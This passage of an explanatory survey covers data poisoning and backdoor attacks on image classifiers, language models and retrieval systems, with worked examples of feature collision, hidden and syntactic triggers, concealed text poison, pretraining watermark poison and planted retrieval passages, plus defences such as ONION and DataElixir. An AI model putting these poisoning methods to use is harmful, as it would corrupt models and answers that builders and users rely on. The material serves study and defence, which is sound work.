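Here φ(p) is the set of features that the fixed layers compute from p. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the poisoned picture and those of the target, so minimizing it gives the last layer similar inputs for both. The second term is the squared pixel distance between the poisoned picture and the base, so minimizing it keeps the picture looking like a speed-limit sign. β sets the weight of pixel changes relative to feature distance.

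Suppose there are only two features, with values (9, 1) for the base and (2, 8) for the target. The squared distance between them is 98. By changing each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.03, the attacker gets a picture with features (3, 7), which reduces the squared feature distance to 2. The squared pixel distance is 3,072 × 0.03², or about 2.8. With β at 0.1, the total is 2 + 0.1 × 2.8, or about 2.3, far lower than the 98 for the unchanged picture. With β at 100, the total would be about 278, so leaving the picture unchanged would be better.

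The builder receives what looks like an ordinary speed-limit sign with the right label. To classify it correctly, the last layer has to put its point, (3, 7), on the speed-limit side of the boundary. The stop sign at (2, 8) is so close that it probably ends up on the same side.

The method's weakness is its dependence on the feature extractor φ. If the builder uses a different network, or lets the early layers change during training, the two pictures may no longer have similar features. Cinà and colleagues report that feature collision works less well when the attacker doesn't know the exact feature extractor. Later attacks computed the poison against several networks at once to reduce this dependence.

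### Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks

Feature collision makes the model misread one particular picture. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) turned it into a backdoor by using a picture with the trigger on it as the target, instead of a plain stop sign. The poison image looked like a speed-limit sign, but its features resembled those of a stop sign with a yellow square. No square appears in the training data, so the builder first sees the trigger when the attacker uses it.

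A backdoor has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, wherever the trigger appears in them. The researchers therefore computed many poisoned images together against varying source pictures and trigger positions. They also replaced the β term with a hard limit, so that each value could change by at most 16 steps.

The main experiment used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, with AlexNet, an early deep network, as the fixed feature extractor. The training set for each pair had 800 clean images of the target class, 800 of the source class and 100 poisoned images, and only the last layer was trained to tell the two classes apart. The trigger was a small square of random colours covering less than 2% of the picture. The poisoned classifiers got 98.2% of clean images right, compared with 99.3% for clean classifiers. On source-class images with the trigger added, the poisoned classifiers'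 accuracy fell to 43.7%. Clean classifiers still got 98.7% of these images right, so the square alone had little effect.

Saha and colleagues also ran a version of the BadNets attack, with a visible square and false labels, under the same conditions. Because there were only two classes, every misread image counts as a success for the attacker:

| Poisoned images added | Attack success rate, visible trigger and false labels | Attack success rate, hidden trigger and correct labels |
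|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

Hiding the trigger had little effect on the attack's success rate here. The differences between the two columns are much smaller than the variation between pairs of classes, which had a standard deviation of around 15 points. Tightening the limit on the perturbation from 16 steps per value to 8 lowered the success rate only from 56.3% to 54.0%. Doubling the width of the visible trigger had a much larger effect, raising the success rate to 88.2%, partly because a larger square can cover the object itself.

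The attack was weaker on harder tasks. With 20 classes, 400 poisoned images made the model misread 69.3% of marked images from one chosen class, but only 30.7% when the trigger was meant to work on every class. With 1,000 classes, the model misread 36% of marked images when 400 training images were poisoned and 63.4% when 1,000 were.

Saha and colleagues call the poison almost impossible to detect by eye. They support this with sample pictures and the 16-step limit, but they did not test it on human reviewers. They also ran a statistical filter over the features, and it missed every poisoned image in eight of the ten pairs. The attacker in these experiments knew which network the builder would use, which is plausible for popular downloads but not certain.

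### What each kind of change hides, and from whom

Researchers have developed several other ways to make a trigger hard to see, and they don't all hide it from the same reviewer.

| Kind of change | What the attacker does to the picture | From whom it hides the attack | What can still give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded noise | Shifts each value by a few steps at most | People looking at the picture | Comparison with the original file |
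| Blending | Lays a faint second image over the picture | People who look quickly | The same overlay in many pictures |
| Warping | Bends the picture slightly | People, who tolerate small distortions | Comparison with the original |
| Frequency-domain change | Strengthens or weakens certain wave patterns across the picture | People, and software that looks for a suspicious patch | The strengths of the picture's wave patterns |
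| Per-image trigger | Computes a different change for each picture | Anyone who looks for one pattern shared by all the poison | The behaviour of the trained model |
| Trigger hidden during training | Copies the trigger's features but not its appearance | Anyone who reviews the training data by eye | The visible trigger when the attacker uses it |

The trade-off between hiding a trigger and making it effective is clearest in blending. If a pixel has a value of 100 and the overlay a value of 200, a blend with 10% overlay gives 110 and a blend with 2% gives 102. The 2% blend is harder to see but gives the model less to learn from, and Cinà and colleagues note that making the blend almost invisible weakened the backdoor. Other attacks use overlays that look innocent, such as a window reflection. As with the blended logos in Silent Branding, viewers may see the change and think nothing of it.

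Frequency-domain changes adjust the strengths of the wave patterns that make up a picture. Software can write any picture as a sum of these patterns, which range from broad gradients to fine stripes. Changing the strength of one pattern changes the entire picture slightly. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, raising one strength by 80 alters no pixel by more than 5 steps. A person looking at the picture would probably miss this, but an analyst who reads the strengths directly would see the jump of 80.

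Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, planted frequency-domain triggers without false labels or control over training. They report that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, reduced normal performance by about 2%, and withstood several filters and detectors. They also say that stronger changes and finer patterns are easier for a network to learn but easier for people to see.

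Their evidence that people won't notice is weaker. It includes a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.1 on one dataset, which corresponds to a typical change of about 16 steps per value, and 26.9 on another, or about 11 steps. The 24.1 is within the range that Liu and colleagues measured for visible patches. This measure ignores where the changes are, so the overlap doesn't prove that people would notice the trigger, but it doesn't support calling the trigger invisible. Yue and colleagues chose the limit on the changes by trying different values and looking at the results themselves.

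Per-image triggers avoid repeating a pattern across the poisoned pictures. If every picture carries the same square, a defender who finds it once can search for it in the rest. Nguyen and Tran trained a generator that computes a separate trigger for each picture and made sure that one picture's trigger doesn't work on another. However, Cinà and colleagues list this attack and the best-known warping attack among those in which the attacker trains the model, as the dishonest contractor does in BadNets. It is unclear how well the same triggers would work for an attacker who can only post pictures.

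The attacker also has to use the trigger later. An attacker in front of a camera can wear a badge or stick a square on a sign, but can't adjust every pixel the camera records. Saha and colleagues therefore hid the trigger only during training and accepted a visible square afterwards. They argue that once an attack is under way, setting off the backdoor easily matters more than hiding the trigger. Whole-image changes suit attackers who upload files, for example to an automated content filter.

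### InvLBA and what a 20% poison rate means

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* presents InvLBA, an attack that combines an invisible trigger with correct labels in a newer setting. Model builders with few photographs sometimes enlarge their dataset with an image generator, which makes several variations of each original. In InvLBA, the attacker runs the generator and slightly alters the compressed description of each picture that it works on, partway through the process. The generator then turns the altered description into a natural-looking picture, so the trigger is a subtle difference in the content instead of a layer of noise on top.

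The test with 20 participants mentioned earlier used 200 groups of five images for each of three datasets. Participants had to pick out the one poisoned image in each group. They chose wrongly 80.8%, 80.4% and 79.5% of the time, while guessing at random would be wrong 80% of the time.

This is stronger evidence than most studies of the kind offer. The percentages are consistent with 4,000 choices per dataset, the number 20 people would make if each judged all 200 groups. With that many choices, guessing would nearly always give a result between about 79% and 81%, so even a weak ability to spot the poison would probably have shown in the results. But the participants compared pictures with each other, not with the unaltered originals, so the test shows only that the pictures were natural-looking, which is a weaker property than being imperceptible, as those terms were used earlier. The InvLBA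 paper also notes that generated pictures contain small flaws anyway, which makes a trigger harder to identify.

The researchers set the poison rate at 20% in all their experiments, but by this they mean 20% of the images in the target class. Each dataset grew to five times its original size, so the average class sizes give an approximate poison count and a share of the whole dataset:

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned images | Share of whole dataset | Attack success rate |
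|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S (small everyday images) | 10 | 100 | 2% | 98.3% |
| CelebA-S (faces) | 8 | 100 | 2.5% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet-10-S (photographs) | 10 | 100 | 2% | 72.4% |
| Pets | 37 | 104 | 0.5% | 69.1% |
| Caltech-101 (mixed objects) | 102 | 30 | 0.2% | 53.2% |
| Cars | 196 | 42 | 0.1% | 39.9% |

A classifier learns what a class looks like mainly from that class's own examples, and here one in five of those examples carried the trigger. The poison rate was much lower as a share of the whole dataset, and a few dozen images take little work to poison. The poison was also more concentrated in the target class in Saha and colleagues' experiment, where the 100 poisoned images they added made up 11% of that class and 6% of all the training images.

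How feasible this is for an outsider depends on whether the attack needs a fixed share of a class's images or a fixed number of them. Suppose a builder collects 5,000 photographs of speed-limit signs from the web. If the attack needs a fifth of the class, the attacker has to get 1,000 poisoned photographs into it, but if it needs a fixed number, 100 may be enough. Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant number for language models, but image classifiers may not behave the same way. The InvLBA experiments always used 20%, so they can't show which is true.

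In this setting, the attacker supplies four fifths of the training images and can poison as many as needed. Such an attacker is a supplier the builder trusts, such as a company that sells augmented data. The classes most vulnerable to a stranger on the internet are probably rare ones, such as an unusual road sign or an obscure brand, where a few dozen pictures can be a fifth of all available images.

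InvLBA also depends less on the exact target model than feature collision does. When the researchers computed the trigger against one network and the builder trained a different one, the attack succeeded 50% to 98% of the time. But the attacker has to add the trigger to each test picture by altering the picture's compressed description, so again a sticker on a real sign would not work.

### What resizing, compression and retraining do to the poison

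After an attacker alters a picture, builders usually shrink it to a standard size before training, which replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with something close to their average. If the attacker raised one pixel by 8 steps and lowered its neighbour by 8, the changes cancel out in the average, but if the attacker raised both by 8, the change survives in full. Tanay and Griffin describe the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet as mostly fine-grained, and shrinking tends to damage perturbations of that kind.

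JPEG compression, which most websites use for photographs, describes small blocks of the picture as sums of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds fine patterns more coarsely because people are less sensitive to them. Suppose an attacker raises a pattern's strength from 3 to 17. Rounding to multiples of 40 turns both values into 0 and erases the change, while rounding to multiples of 10 turns them into 0 and 20, which makes the change slightly larger. Some triggers hide information in the last binary digit of each pixel value, which changes the value by at most 1, and compression is likely to destroy most of that information.

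Incidental processing therefore stops some perturbations that no reviewer would see, without extra work for the builder. It isn't a reliable defence, though, because an attacker who expects a particular step can plan for it, as Yue and colleagues did for common image filters. Saha and colleagues worked with pictures at the network's input size and don't report how well their poison works after resizing or compression, so their attack may succeed less often than reported on pictures that have been shared on the web.

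Builders can also clean pictures on purpose. DataElixir uses an image generator to remove trigger features from each training picture and restore the normal ones. In the InvLBA tests, it lowered the attack success rate from 98.3% to 78.3% on the small everyday images, from 72.4% to 51.2% on the photographs and from 97.6% to 81.5% on the faces. The backdoor still worked more than half the time on all three. A trigger in the content of a picture may be harder to remove this way than a layer of noise, since the generator is meant to preserve the content.

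Retraining more of the network weakens feature collision in particular. Saha and colleagues computed poison against an earlier layer of AlexNet. The attack succeeded 49.6% of the time when they trained only the last layer from scratch, and 35.4% when they trained the last three. They didn't try training the entire network from scratch, where the features the poison relies on might not form in the same way. For that case, Cinà and colleagues point to attacks that approximate the two-level problem directly, including MetaPoison and the method by Geiping and colleagues.

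### Glaze, Nightshade and their removal

Artists use the same techniques to protect their work. Glaze and Nightshade, free tools from researchers at the University of Chicago, add faint perturbations to a picture before the artist posts it. Glaze is meant to stop an image generator from learning an artist's style. As in feature collision, it moves the picture towards a different style in the model's features while keeping the pixels close to the original. Nightshade is meant to damage generators that train on the altered pictures. If enough altered pictures of one subject enter a training set, the generator should learn to produce the wrong thing, such as cats when people ask for dogs. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes Nightshade as part of a broader protest against companies that train on creative work without permission.

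Both tools poison data, but the people who use them have different motives from those of the attackers described so far. An artist's task is also harder in one respect than that of most attackers, who need a few dozen poisoned pictures to work once. Glaze has to protect every picture an artist publishes against every model that anyone might later train on it, and the artist can't update copies that strangers have already made.

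A perturbation that people cannot see can still have a regular structure that software recognises. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) studied both protections using LightShed, a tool presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. For each picture, LightShed produces a score for whether a perturbation is present, an estimate of the perturbation, and a cleaned copy with that estimate subtracted. It could learn to do this because the protection tools are public, so anyone can run them and compare pictures before and after. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) claims that general-purpose image models can remove many such protections without special training.

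This helps builders who are worried about malicious poisoning, at least when the perturbations come from known tools. If an attacker keeps the method private, the defender has no matching pairs to learn from. Artists are still protected if the builder throws out the pictures found to be perturbed, which is what most users of Glaze want, because the model never learns from them. They lose that protection if the builder cleans the pictures and trains on them.

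## How triggers are concealed in text

An attacker can hide a change in a picture by raising a pixel value from 100 to 101. Text has no equivalent, because even a one-letter change from one real word to another, such as "good" to "food", is immediately visible to readers. Attackers therefore nearly always conceal poison in text by making it natural-looking, in the sense used earlier, rather than imperceptible.

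This is less of a handicap for poisoning than for adversarial examples, because an attacker who plants poison can write new text, and someone checking the data then has no original to compare it with. An attacker who alters a review to fool a trained classifier has to keep its meaning, and a reader may have the original.

### Searching for words with gradients

A language model turns each token into an embedding, and the numbers in an embedding can vary smoothly, like pixel values. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient g, which shows how the attacker's loss (the distance from the attacker's goal) changes as the embedding moves. But hardly any point along the way is the embedding of a real token, so the attacker has to jump from one token to another. The gradient gives an estimate of what each jump would do:

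estimated change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · g

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current word is at (1, 1), and g is (−2, 1). A replacement at (3, 1) has an estimated effect of −4, which helps the attacker, while one at (0, 2) has an estimated effect of +3.

The estimate uses the slope at the old word, so it is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, therefore used it only to shortlist the 50 most promising tokens for a position. They then calculated the loss for each and kept the best. With a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every replacement of a single token would take a million calculations, and the shortlist cuts this to 1,000. Trying every possible text is infeasible because there are about 10^94 of them.

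In poisoning, the loss depends on a model that somebody else will train later, so the attacker faces the same two-level problem as with images. Wallace and colleagues approximated the builder's training run with a single training step and used several surrogate models so the poison would not depend on one set of weights. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) avoided jumps between tokens during the search by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of all tokens. They adjusted the weights smoothly and drew actual tokens at the end.

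Neither search rewards readable text. If 100 of the 50,000 tokens would sound natural at any given position, only about 1 in 10^54 strings of 20 tokens reads naturally. The most effective string is almost certainly not one of them, so an unconstrained search produces gibberish. An attacker can add a penalty for surprising text, as some attacks on retrieval collections do, but the penalty rules out many of the most effective strings.

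### Odd characters and inserted words

Many attackers pick a trigger rather than compute one. The main kinds differ in what a reader sees and which checks can expose them.

| Trigger | What a reader sees | Check that can expose it | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike or invisible characters | Normal text | Character normalisation | Some languages need the unusual characters |
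| Inserted word or sentence | Something out of place | Removal of words that raise perplexity | It also removes rare but innocent words |
| Unusual syntax or style | Slightly stiff or old-fashioned text | Comparison of sentence forms with those in clean data | It requires clean data of the same kind |
| Ordinary phrase | Normal text | No reliable check of the text itself | The reviewer doesn't know which phrase matters |

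Computers store each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same but have different numbers, and some characters are invisible. In text, only triggers made of such characters can be truly imperceptible to a reader, but software can find them easily. Character normalisation replaces look-alikes with a standard form and deletes invisible characters, so it can remove a trigger even if the builder doesn't know what it is. The rules must allow for languages such as Persian and Hindi, which use certain invisible characters in normal spelling. Deliberate misspellings are a cruder method. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, note that people easily see such character changes and that spelling and grammar checkers can even reverse them.

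An inserted word usually breaks the flow of a sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a defence on this. For every word in an input, ONION calculates

suspicion score = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity of the sentence without the word

ONION scores each word by how much the sentence's perplexity falls when that word is removed. If removing a word lowers the perplexity from 300 to 150, the word scores 150. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold before passing the sentence to the model, which may remove the trigger. The builder can set the threshold using clean sentences.

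ONION measures how well a word fits its sentence by checking how much the perplexity changes when the word is removed. Qi and colleagues tried it on five attacks that insert words or sentences, with three datasets and two kinds of model, one of which was BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. The attack success rate fell by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by about one point. Choosing common words as triggers gave the attacker little protection, because a common word in a random place also fits badly. On film reviews classified by BERT, the success rate fell from 100% to 40% with rare words and from 93% to 39% with common ones. With a whole inserted sentence, it fell only from 100% to 76%, probably because the sentence's words fit together and removing just one barely changes the perplexity.

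But ONION often misses triggers. In the film reviews with a rare-word trigger, it left the trigger in 222 of 912 cases, and the backdoor worked in all of them. When it did remove the trigger, the model still gave the attacker's answer 18% of the time, though at least some of those cases must be ordinary mistakes. ONION also deletes words that aren't triggers. It gave the word "soccer" in one harmless review a score of 86.90, slightly higher than the 86.88 it gave a real trigger in another review.

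### Hidden Killer and triggers without a trigger word

Deleting words does little good when no single word is the trigger. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used sentence structure as the trigger. Paraphrasing software rewrote ordinary sentences to open with a subordinate clause, a form that was rare in the datasets. For instance, "I stayed at home because it rained" would become "Because it rained, I stayed at home". The researchers gave the rewritten sentences the attacker's label and trained models on them together with normal data. To set off the backdoor, they rewrote an input in the same way.

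The attack was tested on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting offensive tweets and sorting news by topic. Against BERT it succeeded 98.2% to 99.9% of the time, and it still succeeded 91.5% to 99.5% of the time after further training on clean data. Accuracy on clean film reviews fell from 92.2% to 90.9%. The ONION defence lowered the success rate by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

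The drawback was the large amount of poison used. The poison rate was 20% in most experiments and 30% in those with further training. For the film reviews, 20% means about 1,400 of 6,920 sentences, many of them with a false label. That amount fits an attacker who supplies the whole dataset much better than an outsider who can add only a few items.

Using a rare sentence structure as a trigger also lets defenders detect the attack by counting. Qi and colleagues compared six structures and found that rarer ones worked better, with success rates rising from 88.9% for a structure found in 32% of clean sentences to 96.9% for one found in 0.01%. At that frequency, a clean set of 6,920 reviews should contain about one such sentence, but the poisoned set contained around 1,400. Software that parses the sentences and compares the counts with those in similar clean data would find the excess immediately,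 even though each sentence looks fine by itself.

The result for the common structure is odd if syntax alone was the trigger. If the model had learned that this structure means "positive", it would have misclassified every negative review with that structure. Assuming that half of the reviews are negative, accuracy would have fallen by about 16 points, but it was only 3.7 points lower than with the rarest structure. The model must also have been using something else, probably patterns of wording that the paraphrasing software leaves behind, which a defender could look for too.

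Human reviewers missed most syntactic triggers. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal ones, had three annotators judge whether each was human-written or machine-altered, and took the majority verdict. Judging from the published scores, the annotators caught about 29 of the 40 poisoned sentences when the trigger was an inserted word, 38 when it was an inserted sentence, and only about 2 when it was the syntax. The syntactically rewritten sentences also had a lower average perplexity than the clean reviews (187 compared with 224), so a perplexity filter would be less likely to flag them. Some of the paper's examples are clumsy, but film reviews are full of fragments and strange sentences, which probably helped the attack.

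Paraphrasing an input can destroy a syntactic trigger, but it also makes the model less accurate. When Qi and colleagues translated film reviews into Chinese and back, the attack's success rate against BERT fell only from 98.2% to 91.6%. Rewriting every input into a common structure lowered it to 62.0%. The two methods reduced the accuracy of even a model without a backdoor by 7 and 10 points respectively, so Qi and colleagues consider both impractical.

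Later attacks moved to other abstract features. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes one that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines a rare sentence structure with the subjunctive mood. However, according to *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), triggers based on syntax or style seem to be stealthier than single words but less effective.

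Defences have also moved beyond single odd words. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) replaces words in a sentence. If the sentence's structure alone determines the model's answer, the answer should stay the same when the words change. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's internal features instead of the visible text. Hidden Killer is still a standard test case. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for example, uses it with triggers in 10% of the examples from outside the target class.

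### Poison that never mentions the trigger

An attacker can also choose a phrase that people already use, such as the name of a product or a film. Innocent users then set off the backdoor themselves, as ordinary people wearing sunglasses do when sunglasses are the trigger. Wallace and colleagues describe a company that uses a classifier to measure public opinion. If someone has poisoned the classifier to treat every mention of a phone as positive, the company would conclude that customers love the phone.

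The obvious way to plant such a trigger is to write negative sentences that contain the phrase and label them positive. If the builder notices that the model behaves strangely whenever the phrase appears, a text search can find these sentences. Wallace and colleagues therefore started from such sentences and used the gradient search to replace tokens until none of the phrase remained. The edited sentences still pushed the model's weights in roughly the direction the attacker wanted.

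The main experiment added 50 poisoned examples to the 67,439 in a film-review dataset, a poison rate of about 0.07%. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on this data and then tested on 100 negative sentences containing the trigger phrase. When the poisoned examples included the phrase, the classifier labelled all 100 sentences positive, for each of three phrases. When they left it out, the success rate was 49% for the title of a James Bond film. Accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 points. Removing the phrase from the poison roughly halved the success rate in this case, but the attack still used much less poison than Hidden Killer.

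Other tasks were harder to poison. Wallace and colleagues trained a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, along with 150 poisoned examples that never named a certain phone. Nearly 20% of what it then wrote about the phone was negative. They also got a German-to-English translation model to turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". This worked every time with more than 30 poisoned examples that contained the phrase. When the examples left out the phrase but kept the word "coffee", which the researchers allowed for this task, the success rate reached just over 40% with up to 150 examples.

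The attacker in these tests knew the type of model the builder would use, but not its weights. Wallace and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because builders tend to use the same few designs.

A text search misses the concealed poison, but a careful reader could spot it because much of it is gibberish. A perplexity filter struggled to find it, even though gibberish should score as surprising. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to rank 6,970 training sentences from most to least surprising. The first 622 included 18 of the 50 poisoned sentences. A random 622 would include four or five, so the ranking helped, but most of the poisoned sentences were ranked among film reviews that were just as odd. A current model would probably separate the poison from the reviews better.

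A defender who already knows the trigger phrase can also rank the training sentences by how close their embeddings are to those of the inputs the model misclassifies. When Wallace and colleagues tried this, they had to go through 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data, to find 42 of the 50 poisoned ones. They also found that the model learned the poison more slowly than its real task, so stopping training early weakened the attack. But a builder who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its effect, and so can't tell when to stop.

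Poison that is both fluent and built around an ordinary phrase is even harder to detect. The dataset's builder could check whether any phrase occurs more often than normal, but harmless phrases also become more common, as a film's title does when the film comes out, and a large dataset contains millions of phrases to check. The builder also can't rely on harmful content to reveal the poison. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports that a single ordinary word can trigger harmful answers even when the training data contains no harmful answers.

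### Winter Soldier and behaviour absent from the data

Wallace and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned examples. Bouaziz and colleagues tried to remove the target behaviour too, and they inserted their poison much earlier, during a language model's pretraining. Their main purpose was defensive. They wanted dataset owners to be able to use poison as a hidden mark that shows whether somebody trained a model on their data.

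The dataset's owner first picks a secret prompt and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. In the main tests, the prompt is a string of 256 random tokens. Putting both directly into the dataset would teach a model the connection, but a builder can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. The owner therefore computes passages that don't contain the secret but push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on it would. To check a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the 20 tokens the model ranks most likely at each step.

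The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that never saw the dataset has a chance of 20/49,136, or about 1 in 2,460, of having a given response token in its top 20. For all five tokens of a response, the chance is

(20/49,136)⁵ ≈ 10^−17

If only some of the tokens appear, the binomial formula gives the probability.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens of text. In most tests they poisoned about 0.003% of the tokens, or 150,000 out of 5 billion. With four secrets of five response tokens each, the largest model gave a result that a clean model would have a probability of about 10^−55 of producing by chance. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

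That probability rules out luck, but it doesn't measure how reliably a model gives the secret response. The share of response tokens in the top 20 is more informative, and it rose with model size, from 20% for the smallest model to 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. For a five-token response, 20% means one token, and a clean model would rank one of the five in its top 20 about once in 500 attempts. Even 100% means only that the right tokens were among the 20 most likely, so in normal use the model might still have written something else.

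The number of poisoned tokens seemed to matter more than their share of the dataset, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. Bouaziz and colleagues kept the number at about 150,000 while enlarging the dataset from 5 billion tokens to 10 billion and then 20 billion. The proportion of response tokens in the top 20 was 25% at the first two sizes and 20% at the largest.

The paper describes the poison as sharing no run of tokens with the secret. That seems too strong, because its sample repeats several short fragments of the secret sequence, so the model may partly have learned the pieces and joined them up. But placing individual tokens of the prompt and the response in the same passages doesn't explain the whole effect. Poison made only that way, for comparison, gave a probability of 10^−4 at best on the middle model, compared with 10^−14 for the computed poison.

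The method has clear advantages as proof that somebody used a dataset. Many earlier tests check whether a model predicts the dataset's text suspiciously well. In the same experiments, the better of two such tests on ordinary training samples gave a probability of only 0.025, and it required the model's full output probabilities, which companies rarely provide. The computed mark also survived further training on a billion clean tokens. It partly carried over to a model that split text into different tokens, where 59% of the response tokens were in the top 20, but the formula for the probability no longer holds there. The owner has to add the mark before publishing the dataset, so it can't protect anything already online.

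The attack is much weaker for an outsider than the 0.003% suggests. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the poison look natural, and a public quality classifier rated every passage as low quality. They added the passages directly to a finished collection, but text from the open web would go through such filters first. They also believe that a perplexity filter would catch the poison, but their evidence is unclear. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison and no figure for clean text. As perplexity is usually defined, 8.6 would mean very predictable text, but the poison is gibberish, so the number may be a logarithm. They warn that somebody could use the same technique to plant harmful behaviour and that later versions may be harder to spot.

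### What people notice in altered text

Small tests like the one for Hidden Killer are typical. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers on adversarial text, and only six had tested both whether the text kept its meaning for people and whether it looked natural. Five of those six had fewer than ten participants.

They then ran a much larger study with 378 people. It covered nine attacks that replace words in short film and service reviews to fool an already trained classifier, so the altered texts were adversarial examples, not poison. Each participant saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time in random order, and judged whether a computer had altered them. Participants flagged 60.3% of the altered texts (46.5% to 68.5%, depending on the attack) and 21.4% of the originals. In the altered texts they flagged, they picked out 45% of the replaced words.

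The replacements often damaged the meaning as well. Participants correctly labeled 88.8% of the original texts as positive or negative, but only 71.9% of the altered ones. This is a problem for clean-label poisoning because a person may no longer agree with the label of an example whose meaning has shifted.

Unclear meaning was the strongest sign that a text had been altered. Participants flagged 86.8% of altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is close to the rate for original texts. The attacks in the study swap words one at a time, which easily produces sentences that don't quite make sense. A modern language model can rewrite a whole sentence and keep it clear, so people would probably detect fewer of its changes.

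Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors don't make people suspicious. Their figures seem to show that participants flagged 44.6% of texts with errors and 73.0% of texts without. They found this surprising, but they may have swapped the answers to the grammar question in their analysis. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant no errors. If the answers were swapped, participants were more suspicious of texts with bad grammar. A swap would also explain why participants appeared to report fewer errors as more words were replaced, even though a grammar checker found more.

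The 39-point gap between altered and original texts is far larger than the annotators' gap of about 5 points for Hidden Killer. The two studies used different kinds of change and different readers, so they don't contradict each other. But judgments from only three annotators are weak evidence that a trigger is invisible.

The large study used only English reviews of at most 50 words. Half of the reviews were altered, and participants knew that some were. There seems to be no study of similar size on poison written by a current language model, on long documents, or on readers who have no reason to expect poison. People might miss an odd sentence more easily in a ten-page report than in a two-line review, or they might notice it more easily because formal writing is more uniform.

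## Adversarial passages in the documents a model retrieves

A passage planted in a retrieval collection can read like an ordinary news report, because it only needs to contain a wrong answer to a question.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever, the part of the system that searches the collection, must rank the passage high enough to fetch it, and the passage must then change the model's answer. Many passages meet only one condition. For example, a page that discusses a question at length without answering it may rank first but have no effect on the answer. A persuasive lie about another subject never reaches the model because the retriever doesn't fetch it.

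### How one passage displaces another

To compare embeddings, a retriever can scale each one to length 1 and calculate the similarity of a question q and a passage d as

similarity = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

This is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose there are only two, one for how much a text concerns schools and one for how much it concerns traffic rules. Someone asks about the speed limit outside a school. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the system fetches the two most similar passages.

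| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Council notice with the correct limit | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| General guide to traffic rules | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| Planted passage in fluent English with a false limit | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Planted passage of computed gibberish | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |

Before the attack, the system fetches the notice and the guide. The fluent planted passage replaces the guide, so the model reads one correct limit and one false one. If the system fetched only one passage, the fluent version would rank just below the notice and be left out, but the gibberish would rank first and be fetched.

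As in training poisoning, requiring fluent text rules out many of the strings that would score highest. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured this effect by computing planted passages under different perplexity limits. The planted passage was among the first ten retrieved (the hit rate at 10) for 87.9% of questions with a limit of 80, 84.6% with a limit of 50, and 76.3% with a limit of 30, which is close to the clean passages' average perplexity of 28.4.

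Adding a sentence to change the model's answer can also make the passage harder to retrieve, because it changes the passage's embedding. Qian took the top-ranked passage for each question and added a sentence with a false answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The edited passage ranked in the top 10 for only 38.2% of questions, even though the added sentence was on topic.

### From gibberish to readable passages

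In 2023, Zhong and colleagues showed that an attacker could compute passages that a retriever would rank highly for chosen questions. Their attack addressed only the retrieval condition, and the passages were mostly gibberish. In 2024, *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, also addressed the generation condition, with passages meant to make the model give a particular wrong answer. *AgentPoison*, from the same year, targeted the memories and knowledge bases of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps.

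PoisonedRAG reported a 97% success rate with five planted passages per question. It counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, which would include a sentence rejecting that answer. When Qian repeated the attack with one planted passage per question and had GPT-4 judge whether the output endorsed the false answer, the success rate was 48.2%. The smaller number of passages and the stricter scoring probably explain much of the difference, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to how often a single planted passage succeeds.

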